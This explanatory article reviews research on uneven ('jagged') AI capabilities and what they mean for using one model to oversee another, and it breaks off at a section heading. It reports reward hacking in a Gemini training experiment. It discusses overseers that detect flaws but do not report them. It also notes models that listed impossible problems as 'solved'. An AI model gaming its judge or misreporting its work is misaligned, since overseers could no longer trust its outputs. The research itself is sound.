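# Measuring uneven AI capabilities to decide when a model can oversee other models

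## What is a model trusted to do when it oversees another?

AI developers increasingly use one model to check the work of another. The model that checks is the overseer, and the model it checks is the supervised model. Both are usually large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from very large bodies of text and can then answer questions, write code and operate other software. The practice has spread because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out, models are cheaper, faster and more plentiful than human annotators.

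An overseer is useful only where its judgement is good, and language models are unevenly competent. The same model can solve a problem that defeats most specialists and fail one that most adults would find trivial. Researchers call this jaggedness, and it makes an average score a poor guide to where a model is reliable. Jaggedness is a bigger problem in an overseer than in a model that only answers questions. People delegate checking to avoid doing it themselves, so an overseer's mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time.

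### The jobs of an overseer

In grading, the overseer reads a question and an answer and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use these judgments to score models on benchmarks, the standard test sets for comparing models, and to filter the training text for new ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier findings that strong model judges agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but are also influenced by an answer's length and its position in the prompt, and favour answers they wrote themselves.

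A critic points out what is wrong with a piece of work and leaves the decision to a person or another model. A good critique includes something they can test. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments on programming problems, this might be an input on which the proposed code fails. Critics also invent problems, which a hurried reader may accept without checking.

An overseer has more influence when it supplies rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training procedure shifts it towards the attempts that earned the most reward. If an AI judge sets the reward, the supervised model adapts to the judge, including its mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge.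 They held the judge fixed and used the average of eight of its votes as the reward. The reward kept rising, but accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73% and then fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Researchers call this reward hacking. When the team added a critic to argue against each solution, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and, more usefully, stayed near that peak. The critic needed a word limit, because without one its objections grew long and the judge sided with them on almost every problem.

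An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling software tools as it goes. An overseer meant to stop a harmful step has to judge it before the agent takes the next one. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for evaluating such overseers, reproduces this constraint by showing the overseer what the agent saw at a given step and what it then produced, but nothing that came later. The overseer writes a short critique of any error that could make the task fail.

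The harm a wrong verdict does depends on how the verdict is used. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that a judge that is occasionally wrong can still be a useful component, but becomes a liability when it has final authority over an optimiser running thousands of iterations, because the optimiser will find and exploit its errors. The Gemini experiment is a fair example. A claim that a model is fit to oversee another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which job the model will do and who, if anyone, can overrule it.

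### Work that people cannot check unaided

A model overseer is convenient when people could check the work themselves, and necessary when the work is too difficult or there is too much of it for them to check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. The term also covers the methods for doing so, often with help from other AI models.

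*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels and measured how far the strong model surpassed the weaker one. Bowman and colleagues used an experimental design called sandwiching, which they took from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model grade the result only at the end.

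All of these need a check that stays informative when the supervised model is wrong, as Gorbett and colleagues observe. Results so far are mixed, and success with human judges or with one pair of models is weak evidence about another overseer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. When groups of models did the judging, no protocol brought a significant gain, even with more judges. Weak-to-strong results also vary with the models used. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a method that, on small open models, closed 97% of the gap between a weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. The same method made no statistically significant difference on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model.

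### Two kinds of error

An overseer that must accept or reject outputs can err by accepting a faulty one or rejecting a sound one. Its miss rate is the share of faulty outputs it accepts. Overall accuracy combines the two errors, so it can hide a high miss rate. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, an overseer that accepts everything is right 95% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%. Elasky and colleagues avoid plain accuracy because it would reward judges that default to one verdict. They score their judges separately on correct and incorrect answers, then average the two scores.

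Which of the two errors does more harm depends on the job. Elasky and colleagues write that in training, accepting a wrong answer teaches the supervised model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. They found that a critic helped mainly with the more harmful error. In the three of their five model pairings where debate worked, it cut the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the rejection of right answers roughly unchanged. The balance is different for an overseer watching an agent, because a missed fault may mean deleted files, and a false alarm halts useful work or sends a person to look for a fault that isn't there. Both errors matter less in grading, at least when only the total counts, because five wrong acceptances and five wrong rejections leave a benchmark score unchanged.

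Either error rate can also vary across an overseer's work. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) treats the known biases of model judges as a catch rate that varies across regions of a task, so the same judge can be lenient in one region and strict in another. A single miss rate is then an average, and it can understate how much the judge misses in the regions where it is lenient.

### Competence and honesty

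An overseer can also fail even when its judgment is correct. Bowman and colleagues separate a model's capability from its alignment. They call a model capable of a task if some modest intervention, such as further training on a moderate number of good examples, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable in this sense but still performs poorly when someone simply asks. Their human participants all make a good-faith effort to judge the work, though the non-experts lack some of the skill the experts have. A model could have the skill but not the good faith, and pass work in which it has detected a flaw.

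Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, which requires the report to be true. An honest overseer may still approve a lot of bad work because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it.

An overseer that cannot detect a flaw looks the same in a log of verdicts as one that detects it and doesn't report it, but the two failures need different remedies. More training or a narrower assignment may help with the first but does little about the second. A high test score shows that a model can tell good work from bad on cases like those in the test, but not that it will report what it finds once in use. A low score may come from inability or from lack of effort. Jaggedness is a matter of competence, and the statistics that measure it are based on the assumption that the model being tested is trying.

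### What jaggedness means

Some definitions of jaggedness compare models with people. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as strong spikes of ability in some domains alongside deficits in others. Because no person is equally good at everything, the paper uses the average of a human population as the baseline, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as that population would count as smooth. This baseline is useful for judging whether a model will surprise its users. It matters less for an overseer, because an error the overseer shares with most people is still an error, and human reviewers may not catch it. In the broader sense, jaggedness is unevenness in what a model can do, and it takes three forms.

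The most familiar kind of unevenness is across abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight groups of abilities for a range of AI systems. Language, social cognition and semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings) were among the strongest, and action planning and object permanence (keeping track of objects out of sight) were among the weakest. The order was much the same across systems. An overseer with this profile might be good at judging an agent's written report but bad at judging its plan.

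Jaggedness can also occur across difficulty levels within one ability. Someone who can integrate a function can usually add two fractions, and most tests for people rely on this pattern. Language models sometimes fail easy items in a subject whose hard items they solve. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) also lists a drop in performance as problems get harder as a form of jaggedness. Even a steep drop of this kind is less of a problem for oversight, because one knows to look for errors among the harder problems.

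The third form appears across near-identical cases. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes models that answer one prompt correctly but get a similar one wrong after a small change in phrasing, length or formatting. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) also describes strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs. An overseer with this weakness might reject faulty code but accept the same code with different variable names.

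Gans, an economist, uses a bridge to explain why averages mislead here. The bridge has equal numbers of safe 2-metre spans and sagging 8-metre spans, so the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. The example shows how an AI model could improve steadily on average and remain as uneven as before, though it comes from a theoretical model and is not evidence about any actual system.

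### Where the idea comes from

This observation predates language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has ever tested it. Researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they naturally suggest an inverse relation. This objection weakens the paradox as a law, but not the claim that AI capabilities are jagged, which requires only that human difficulty be an unreliable guide to machine difficulty.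 If anything, it is a reason to measure capabilities instead of relying on a rule of thumb.

The word "jagged" entered the discussion in September 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published a working paper on a "jagged technological frontier". It described an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom had access to GPT-4. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) gives the results. On product-innovation tasks, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. On a brand-strategy case like those they might well meet at work, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the figures but missed a clue in the interview notes. The consultants were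 in effect overseeing its analysis, but they tended to follow it, and the polished text gave no sign that the task was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

According to *Phrase*, O'Toole's (2026) note on the term's origin, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024. He meant that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems yet struggle with very simple ones, and his example was a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, replied within minutes with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. The paper emphasized tasks that seem equally hard to people but are not equally hard for AI, whereas Karpathy's example is of a model that fails at something far easier than what it can do.

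### Equal accuracy, unequal usefulness

The kind of failure Karpathy describes matters when dividing checking between a model and people. Suppose two overseers each judge 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones, and both are right 90% of the time. Overseer A makes all its errors on the hard cases, and Overseer B makes all its errors on the easy ones. If people have time to recheck only 100 cases and choose the hard ones, they will recheck all of A's errors and none of B's.

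| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 900 easy cases | 0 | 100 |
| Errors on 100 hard cases | 100 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Errors left after people recheck the hard cases | 0 | 100 |
| Errors left, on average, after people recheck 100 random cases | 90 | 90 |

The reviewers remove all of Overseer A's errors but none of Overseer B's, and for B they would have done better to pick cases at random. To remove B's errors, they would have to review all 900 easy cases or find out what the 100 misjudged ones have in common.

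The figures are deliberately extreme. Overseer A does worse than chance on hard accept-or-reject decisions, and most real overseers will fall between the two overseers in the example. The example also assumes that the reviewers are always right and that someone can sort easy cases from hard ones beforehand. The second assumption is more doubtful, because people will usually sort cases by what they themselves find hard, and the consultants in Dell'Acqua's experiment had no obvious sign of which task GPT-4 couldn't do well.

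## Where do models fail easy items and solve hard ones?

An item may count as easy because most people get it right, because most other models do, or because a rubric places it at the bottom of a difficulty scale. These criteria often give different results, so whether a model has failed an easy item depends on the criterion.

### Three yardsticks of difficulty

The most familiar measure of difficulty is how hard an item is for humans. Researchers record the share of people who answer it correctly, ask people how hard it looks, or use a stand-in such as school grade or the number of steps in the solution. They can also measure difficulty for models by the share of models that solve the item. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, refines this by estimating every item's difficulty and every model's ability together. Person-fit statistics then use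 these estimates to flag a test-taker that fails easy items while solving hard ones. Researchers can also use a rubric to rate what an item requires, without looking at results. Depth of Knowledge, a rubric from education research, runs from level 1 for recall and reproduction to level 4 for extended thinking, and newer rubrics give an item a demand level for each of several abilities.

An item can be easy by one measure and hard by another. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) estimates that people would fail about 99% of the time when adding a 22-digit number to a 20-digit one. But the procedure is routine, so a rubric of reasoning depth would presumably rate the sum low, and language models could by then add numbers of 50 digits or more. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025)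 gives an example that is easy for people and hard for models. Someone who can't find a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Almost any adult knows that "it" is the coffee, but most of the models tested, including OpenAI's o3-mini, chose the pen.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined how common such disagreement is, using the recorded answers of more than 4,000 models on each of six standard test sets. They used IRT to estimate how difficult each item was for models, then correlated these estimates with human measures of difficulty. A correlation of 1 would mean the same ranking, and 0 no relation. Most of the correlations were weak, and some were negative. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems. The correlation for the number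 of reasoning steps was 0.49 in grade-school mathematics but −0.08 in competition mathematics. For a set of school science questions, expert ratings and two rubrics, including Depth of Knowledge, also correlated only weakly with difficulty for models. The IRT estimates did predict the results of models outside the sample. The accuracy of the Qwen3 models fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the items to the hardest.

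Smaller comparisons gave similar results. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings and IRT difficulty, using 35 models and 2,000 mathematics problems. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared models' confidence in the correct answer with the share of people who answered correctly. Agreement was highest on intermediate-level English reading items, where it ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model.

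Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that human difficulty predicted model accuracy well on almost all their tasks. Their items vary more in difficulty, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Their addition problems range from one digit to a hundred digits and their science questions from basic to graduate level, whereas Kordi and colleagues ranked items within a single test set, where difficulty varies less. Human judgement may therefore be good enough to tell a routine review case from a very hard one, but a poor way to rank the cases in one queue.

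Which items are hard also depends on the models tested. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026) tested seven models on about 100 programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases. The scores of the top two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, correlate at only 0.42. They differ by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT on six. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) found similar differences on common-sense trick questions like the one in its title, where walking would leave the car behind. Weaker open-weight models tended to fail the same items as each other, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least like those of other models. Difficulty estimates from one group of models may therefore be poor predictors of which items an overseer from outside that group will fail.

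### No error-free level of difficulty

Zhou and colleagues looked for a safe operating range, a level of human difficulty below which a model hardly ever errs. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They gave the models each item in 15 wordings and classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, evasions and replies that did not amount to an answer.

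Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but it was not close to 100% even on the easiest items. No LLaMA model got 60% of those items right after correction for guessing. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard items, and it still made errors on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on items up to medium difficulty.

The newer models also declined to answer less often. Early models often gave no usable answer, and training to follow instructions mostly turned these replies into plausible wrong answers. GPT-4 almost never avoided answering. The models also generally did not avoid hard items more than easy ones. This makes a supervisor's job harder, because an evasive reply at least alerts the supervisor to a problem.

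In a separate study, mostly non-expert participants judged whether the models' outputs were correct. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only items on which the models rarely erred and participants rarely accepted errors. Answers to both are easy to check. On hard items, participants often accepted wrong answers even though they could tell the items were hard. The study did not include models that reason at length before answering or models that use tools, both of which have since become common.

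### Separating model errors from bad questions

By early 2025 the best models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Many people attributed the remaining errors to faulty questions, and some developers stopped reporting GSM8K results. Vendrow and colleagues checked this by cleaning samples from 15 older tests to produce "platinum benchmarks". They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, such as one that began with ten stalls of cows and later referred to twenty.

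Faulty questions accounted for 77% of the errors on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and 48% on GSM8K, but only 10% on the Winograd set, which contains the pen question. The best of the 24 models, OpenAI's o1 at its highest setting, still made two errors on 274 cleaned GSM8K problems and five on 195 Winograd questions. The smaller o3-mini made at most two errors on any of the mathematics sets, but 35 on one set of 164 reading questions.

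Some of the remaining errors followed narrow patterns. On questions about which of two events happened second, three of the models named the first one more than 85% of the time, while others had no trouble. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a division that had come out exactly. In one problem, 67 classrooms of 66 students needed buses with six seats. The model correctly worked out that 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, then answered 738 because nobody can use a fraction of a bus. In similar problems whose correct answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. An overseer with such a quirk could repeatedly get one kind of calculation wrong while checking thousands of others well, and its average score on a broad test would hardly change.

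The cleaning method can miss errors. If an answer key is wrong and all the models give the key's wrong answer, nobody inspects the question and the models are marked correct.

### Rewording and irrelevant details

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that follows an instruction once will also follow close variants of it. They started from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements a program can check, such as a minimum word count, and expanded each prompt into a group of ten. Some variants rephrase the request, some add a compatible requirement, and some change a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit for a group only if it passes all ten prompts.

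GPT-5 was the most reliable of 46 models. It scored 95.9% on the original prompts, and its score on the stricter measure was 18.3% lower, or about 78%. The corresponding drop for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was 54.7%. Some drop is inevitable because the stricter measure requires a model to pass all ten prompts in a group. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in 0.959¹⁰ ≈ 66% of groups. Its actual score was higher, so its failures clustered in particular groups unless the variants were easier than the originals. Such clustering would make an overseer's weak spots easier to map. The stricter measure is the relevant one when a supervised model can resubmit rejected work, because the overseer fails if it accepts even one faulty version.

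*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 unpublished problems in graduate microeconomics. Each problem had a clean version and a version with the same question plus a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Each model answered every version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without.

The models got 58.7% of the clean problems right, and adding the irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but they lost 11.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 13.9 points lost by models with no reasoning mode. When the models had to explain their answers, the final answer followed from the written reasoning in 85% of responses with the passage and 86% without it,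 so a reviewer who checks only for that consistency would see little sign of the drop in accuracy.

Akimitsu also had the models rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between these ratings and accuracy on the clean problems was only −0.185.

| Model's own difficulty rating | Accuracy on clean problems | Accuracy with irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% |
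| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% |

The models could pick out the hardest problems, but their ratings gave little information about the rest. So an overseer told to pass its difficult cases to a person might keep many that it will get wrong.

The loss was also largest on the problems that the models rated easiest, and Akimitsu concludes that irrelevant material does the most harm where a model is most confident. This conclusion is less secure because, in the hardest quarter, 42% of model-problem pairs had no correct answer on any clean attempt, so the passage could not lower their scores. Without such pairs, the trend is weaker and no longer significant at the 5% level.

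### Which failures have gone

Some older failures have largely disappeared from the strongest models. In 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 scored 15% on GAIA, a set of questions that are conceptually simple for people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of such comparisons, notes that this gap has been shrinking.

*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from engineering mechanics. It tested 14 models, including several from late 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each solved all 52 standard problems, while the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 13.

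The same study suggests that the best models have also become better at declining to answer. Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of harder problems. Each pair had a sound version and one that a changed detail made physically impossible. In one pair, a gauge shows the end of a beam moving down when the mechanics require it to move up. The prompt didn't warn models that a problem might be impossible, but they could report "cannot solve" instead of "solved". GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible versions, while Claude Sonnet 5 rejected three and Haiku 4.5 rejected two. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b was the only model that often rejected sound problems too, and it cited the difficulty of the calculation each time.

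Opus 4.8 solved more hard problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected far fewer impossible ones. It solved 19 of a separate set of 25 hard problems and rejected seven of the 30 impossible ones, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, missed 12 of their 90 impossible problems between them. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but 11 then solved a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". An automated checker that read only the status would have accepted those 11. The same models missed 23 of 60 impossible versions of simpler, single-topic problems, a higher rate than on the harder set. The two sets contain different kinds of flaws, so this is only a hint that the models check easy problems less well.

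Models' visual abilities remain very uneven. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other models on 55 benchmarks. Astra scored 92.5 on mathematics problems with images, where people scored 78.7, but only 77.0 on visual recognition, where people scored 98.9. It also scored lower than people at counting objects (82.7 against 94.0). The human scores come from the individual benchmarks, so they come from different groups of people.

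The gap was even wider in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which has 85 visual items such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. These results are from July 2026 and do not include GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. For now, they are a reason to be cautious about any overseer that judges an agent's work from screenshots.

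### Proposed causes

Developers' incentives may partly explain this. Vendrow and colleagues note that the field tends to retire a benchmark once models reach 90–95%, so nobody gains much by removing the last errors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger training collections contain more difficult material, which may crowd out simpler examples, and that training on human feedback has usually penalised answers that hedge. Each of these tendencies would favour progress on hard items over perfect reliability on easy ones.

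In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) attribute jaggedness to abilities that leave few traces in training data and that benchmarks seldom test. Text records what people concluded, but rarely how they noticed that they were going wrong. As an example, they asked the leading models of the time for a web app for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of valid code for a board with movable pieces, but usually supplied impossible positions. One program had already loaded a chess library that could have checked them. The example is consistent with the hypothesis, but testing it would require training models on the missing kind of data, which the paper proposes.

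A long task can also be hard even when each step is easy. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it has a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right.

If the error rate is constant, as this simple model assumes, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds half the time. A lower ratio means that errors become rarer as a task goes on. Mineault and colleagues estimate a ratio of about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, compared with 0.04 for people. Over the same period, the length of task that models complete half the time rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours of human work, but their reliability still declined with task length in much the same pattern.

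### An experiment with a known intermediate step

Researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires in a large model, so they have difficulty telling where an error began. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (October 2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial task simple enough that every correct answer is known.

A small network reads a series of boards. Each board holds four weights, spread over five slots, and only the total in slot 1 matters. A total of 12 or less makes the board low, 24 or more makes it high, and anything in between makes it neutral. A hidden switch is initially off. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. While the switch is off, the next board is low with probability 1/2, neutral with probability 1/4 and high with probability 1/4. While it is on, the next board is high with probability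 1/2, and low and neutral each have probability 1/4. The network trains only to predict the next board's category, with no instruction about totals or the switch.

The network learned the totals unevenly. A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a given quantity from the network's internal state, recovered the slot-1 total on 26–37% of boards before training and on 97–98% afterwards. The probe's accuracy on the other totals, which are not needed for the prediction, fell to 5–10%.

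The network's average prediction error was at most about a fortieth of that of a predictor given the current board but not the earlier ones. But on some specially constructed sequences, its probabilities were off by about 0.25 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). That is the full distance between the switch-on and switch-off probabilities, so the error was as large as if the network had used the probabilities for the wrong switch position.

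There are only 24,435 distinct boards, so the study could test them all. In three training runs with a slightly different curriculum, the networks got the category wrong on 58, 328 and 87 boards. Of these 473 errors, 433 were on boards whose slot-1 total was within one unit of a cutoff, although fewer than 4% of all boards have a total that close. If an overseer has a similar weakness, it would be least reliable on work close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

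Further experiments changed one factor at a time. Some networks also learned to output the totals, but their predictions did not use this output. Feeding it into the prediction cut the number of misread boards by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. Networks given the exact totals misread at most two boards when each possible total had its own input, but between 10 and 317 when the totals were entered as ordinary numbers.

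Training could also destroy an ability the network already had. One experiment began with a component that computed the totals correctly on all 1,555 test cases. After a single training update aimed only at better prediction, the component got 393, 5 and 518 of them right in three runs. When that update was blocked from reaching the component, it still got all 1,555 right.

The experiment shows that a network can be jagged even when its task follows a simple rule, and that gaps in the training data may not be the only cause. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because the networks had about 40,000 parameters and a different design from today's LLMs. Most results also come from only three runs of one kind of task. The constructed sequences reveal failures but don't show how often they would occur in ordinary use. Some failures remain unexplained, including a few in networks that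 received the exact totals. The paper suggests testing larger systems on tasks with a known intermediate step, to see whether they learn that step, use it in their answers and keep it through later training.

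## How can strengths and weaknesses across abilities be measured?

Comparing a model's abilities requires a common scale. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored higher on mathematics problems with images than on visual recognition, but it may not be better at mathematics, because the recognition tests might be harder. Researchers have built common scales from human scores, ratings of what each question requires, and patterns in many models' answers.

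### An index based on human scores

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compare the model with people on each task. They subtract the average human score μ from the model's score x and divide by the standard deviation σ of the human scores. The result, a z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. They then clip it at a limit C, for example 3, so that one vastly superhuman result does not swamp the rest:

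z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

The clipped scores for all N tasks form the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is their standard deviation, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

An index of 0 means the model is equally far above or below the human average on every task. With C = 3, the index cannot exceed 3.

The paper works through an example with two Gemini models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

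| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between a model's two z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean z-score is 0.49, and each of its scores is about 1.50 away from that, so its index is about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro does better on both tests but improved more on the puzzles, which narrowed the gap and lowered the index. Morris and colleagues present the example only to illustrate the calculation, and it is very weak evidence of how jagged either model is overall.

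The choice of human baseline affects the result. In the example, the mathematics baseline comes from people the paper counts as experts, but the puzzle baseline does not. Most adults would get almost nothing right on AIME, so if they were the baseline, both models would probably reach the limit of 3, and the indices would be about 2.01 and 1.26. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would look uneven, with an index of 0.47, because full marks are 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1.

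The choice of tasks matters as much. If someone added three more mathematics tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on each, its index would fall from 1.50 to 1.20, although the model had not changed. Morris and colleagues discuss choosing tasks by cognitive ability, by practical skill or by what people use models for. Cognitive frameworks have a manageable ten to twenty categories, but it is unclear how well a model's score on, for example, a memory test predicts its usefulness at work. Lists of practical skills are easier to interpret but can be very long. One European classification has about 14,000 entries. What people use models for changes as the economy does. For an overseer, the obvious choice would be the kinds of review it is meant to do, with competent human reviewers as the baseline.

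### Different profiles with the same index

Even with well-chosen tasks, the index is a poor guide to oversight. These three invented profiles each cover four abilities:

| Profile | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3, −1) | 2 | 1.73 |
| (−1, −1, −1, 3) | 0 | 1.73 |
| (−1, −1, −1, −1) | −1 | 0 |

The scores differ from their mean by 1, 1, 1 and −3 in the first profile, and by −1, −1, −1 and 3 in the second, so both have a standard deviation of √3 ≈ 1.73. But the first model has only one weak ability and could be a good overseer for any work that doesn't depend on it, while the second has three and is suitable for very little. The third model has the same score on every ability, but it is the worst of the three.

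Reporting the mean as well would separate these three, but it would not show which ability is weak. The profiles (3, 3, 3, −1) and (−1, 3, 3, 3) have the same mean and the same index. If the first ability is reading code and the job is code review, only the model with the first profile is a plausible candidate. Morris and colleagues also mention the median absolute deviation as a way to limit the influence of outliers, but the outlier may matter most for oversight. By that measure, the spread of (3, 3, 3, −1) would be 0, because three of the four scores equal the median.

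The full profile is more useful, though a z-score compares the model with people rather than measuring its error rate. If human scores follow a normal distribution, a model with a z-score of 2 does better than about 98% of people. If most people find only one in ten of the faults in a contract, that model might still miss most of them. The index is probably most useful for tracking successive versions of a model on the same tasks, against the same people.

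### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) does not need human scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in 2026. Its first author, Lexin Zhou, also led the 2024 study that looked for an error-free level of difficulty.

The method starts with 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one kind of demand a question can make, from 0 (none) to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other people's minds and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person, which can make it harder without calling on a particular ability. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance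 that a guess would be wrong, so a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%.

The levels are meant to rise in powers of ten. A question at level *l* should need a group of about 10ˡ people for a 95% chance that at least one answers it correctly (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026, supplement to the *Nature* version). If people answer independently, about 26% of them would succeed at level 1 and 0.3% at level 3.

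GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. It rated one medical question 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. These ratings can show that a benchmark measures more than intended. For example, a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable use of most of the other abilities, so a model could do badly on it for reasons unrelated to logic.

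### From answers to an ability profile

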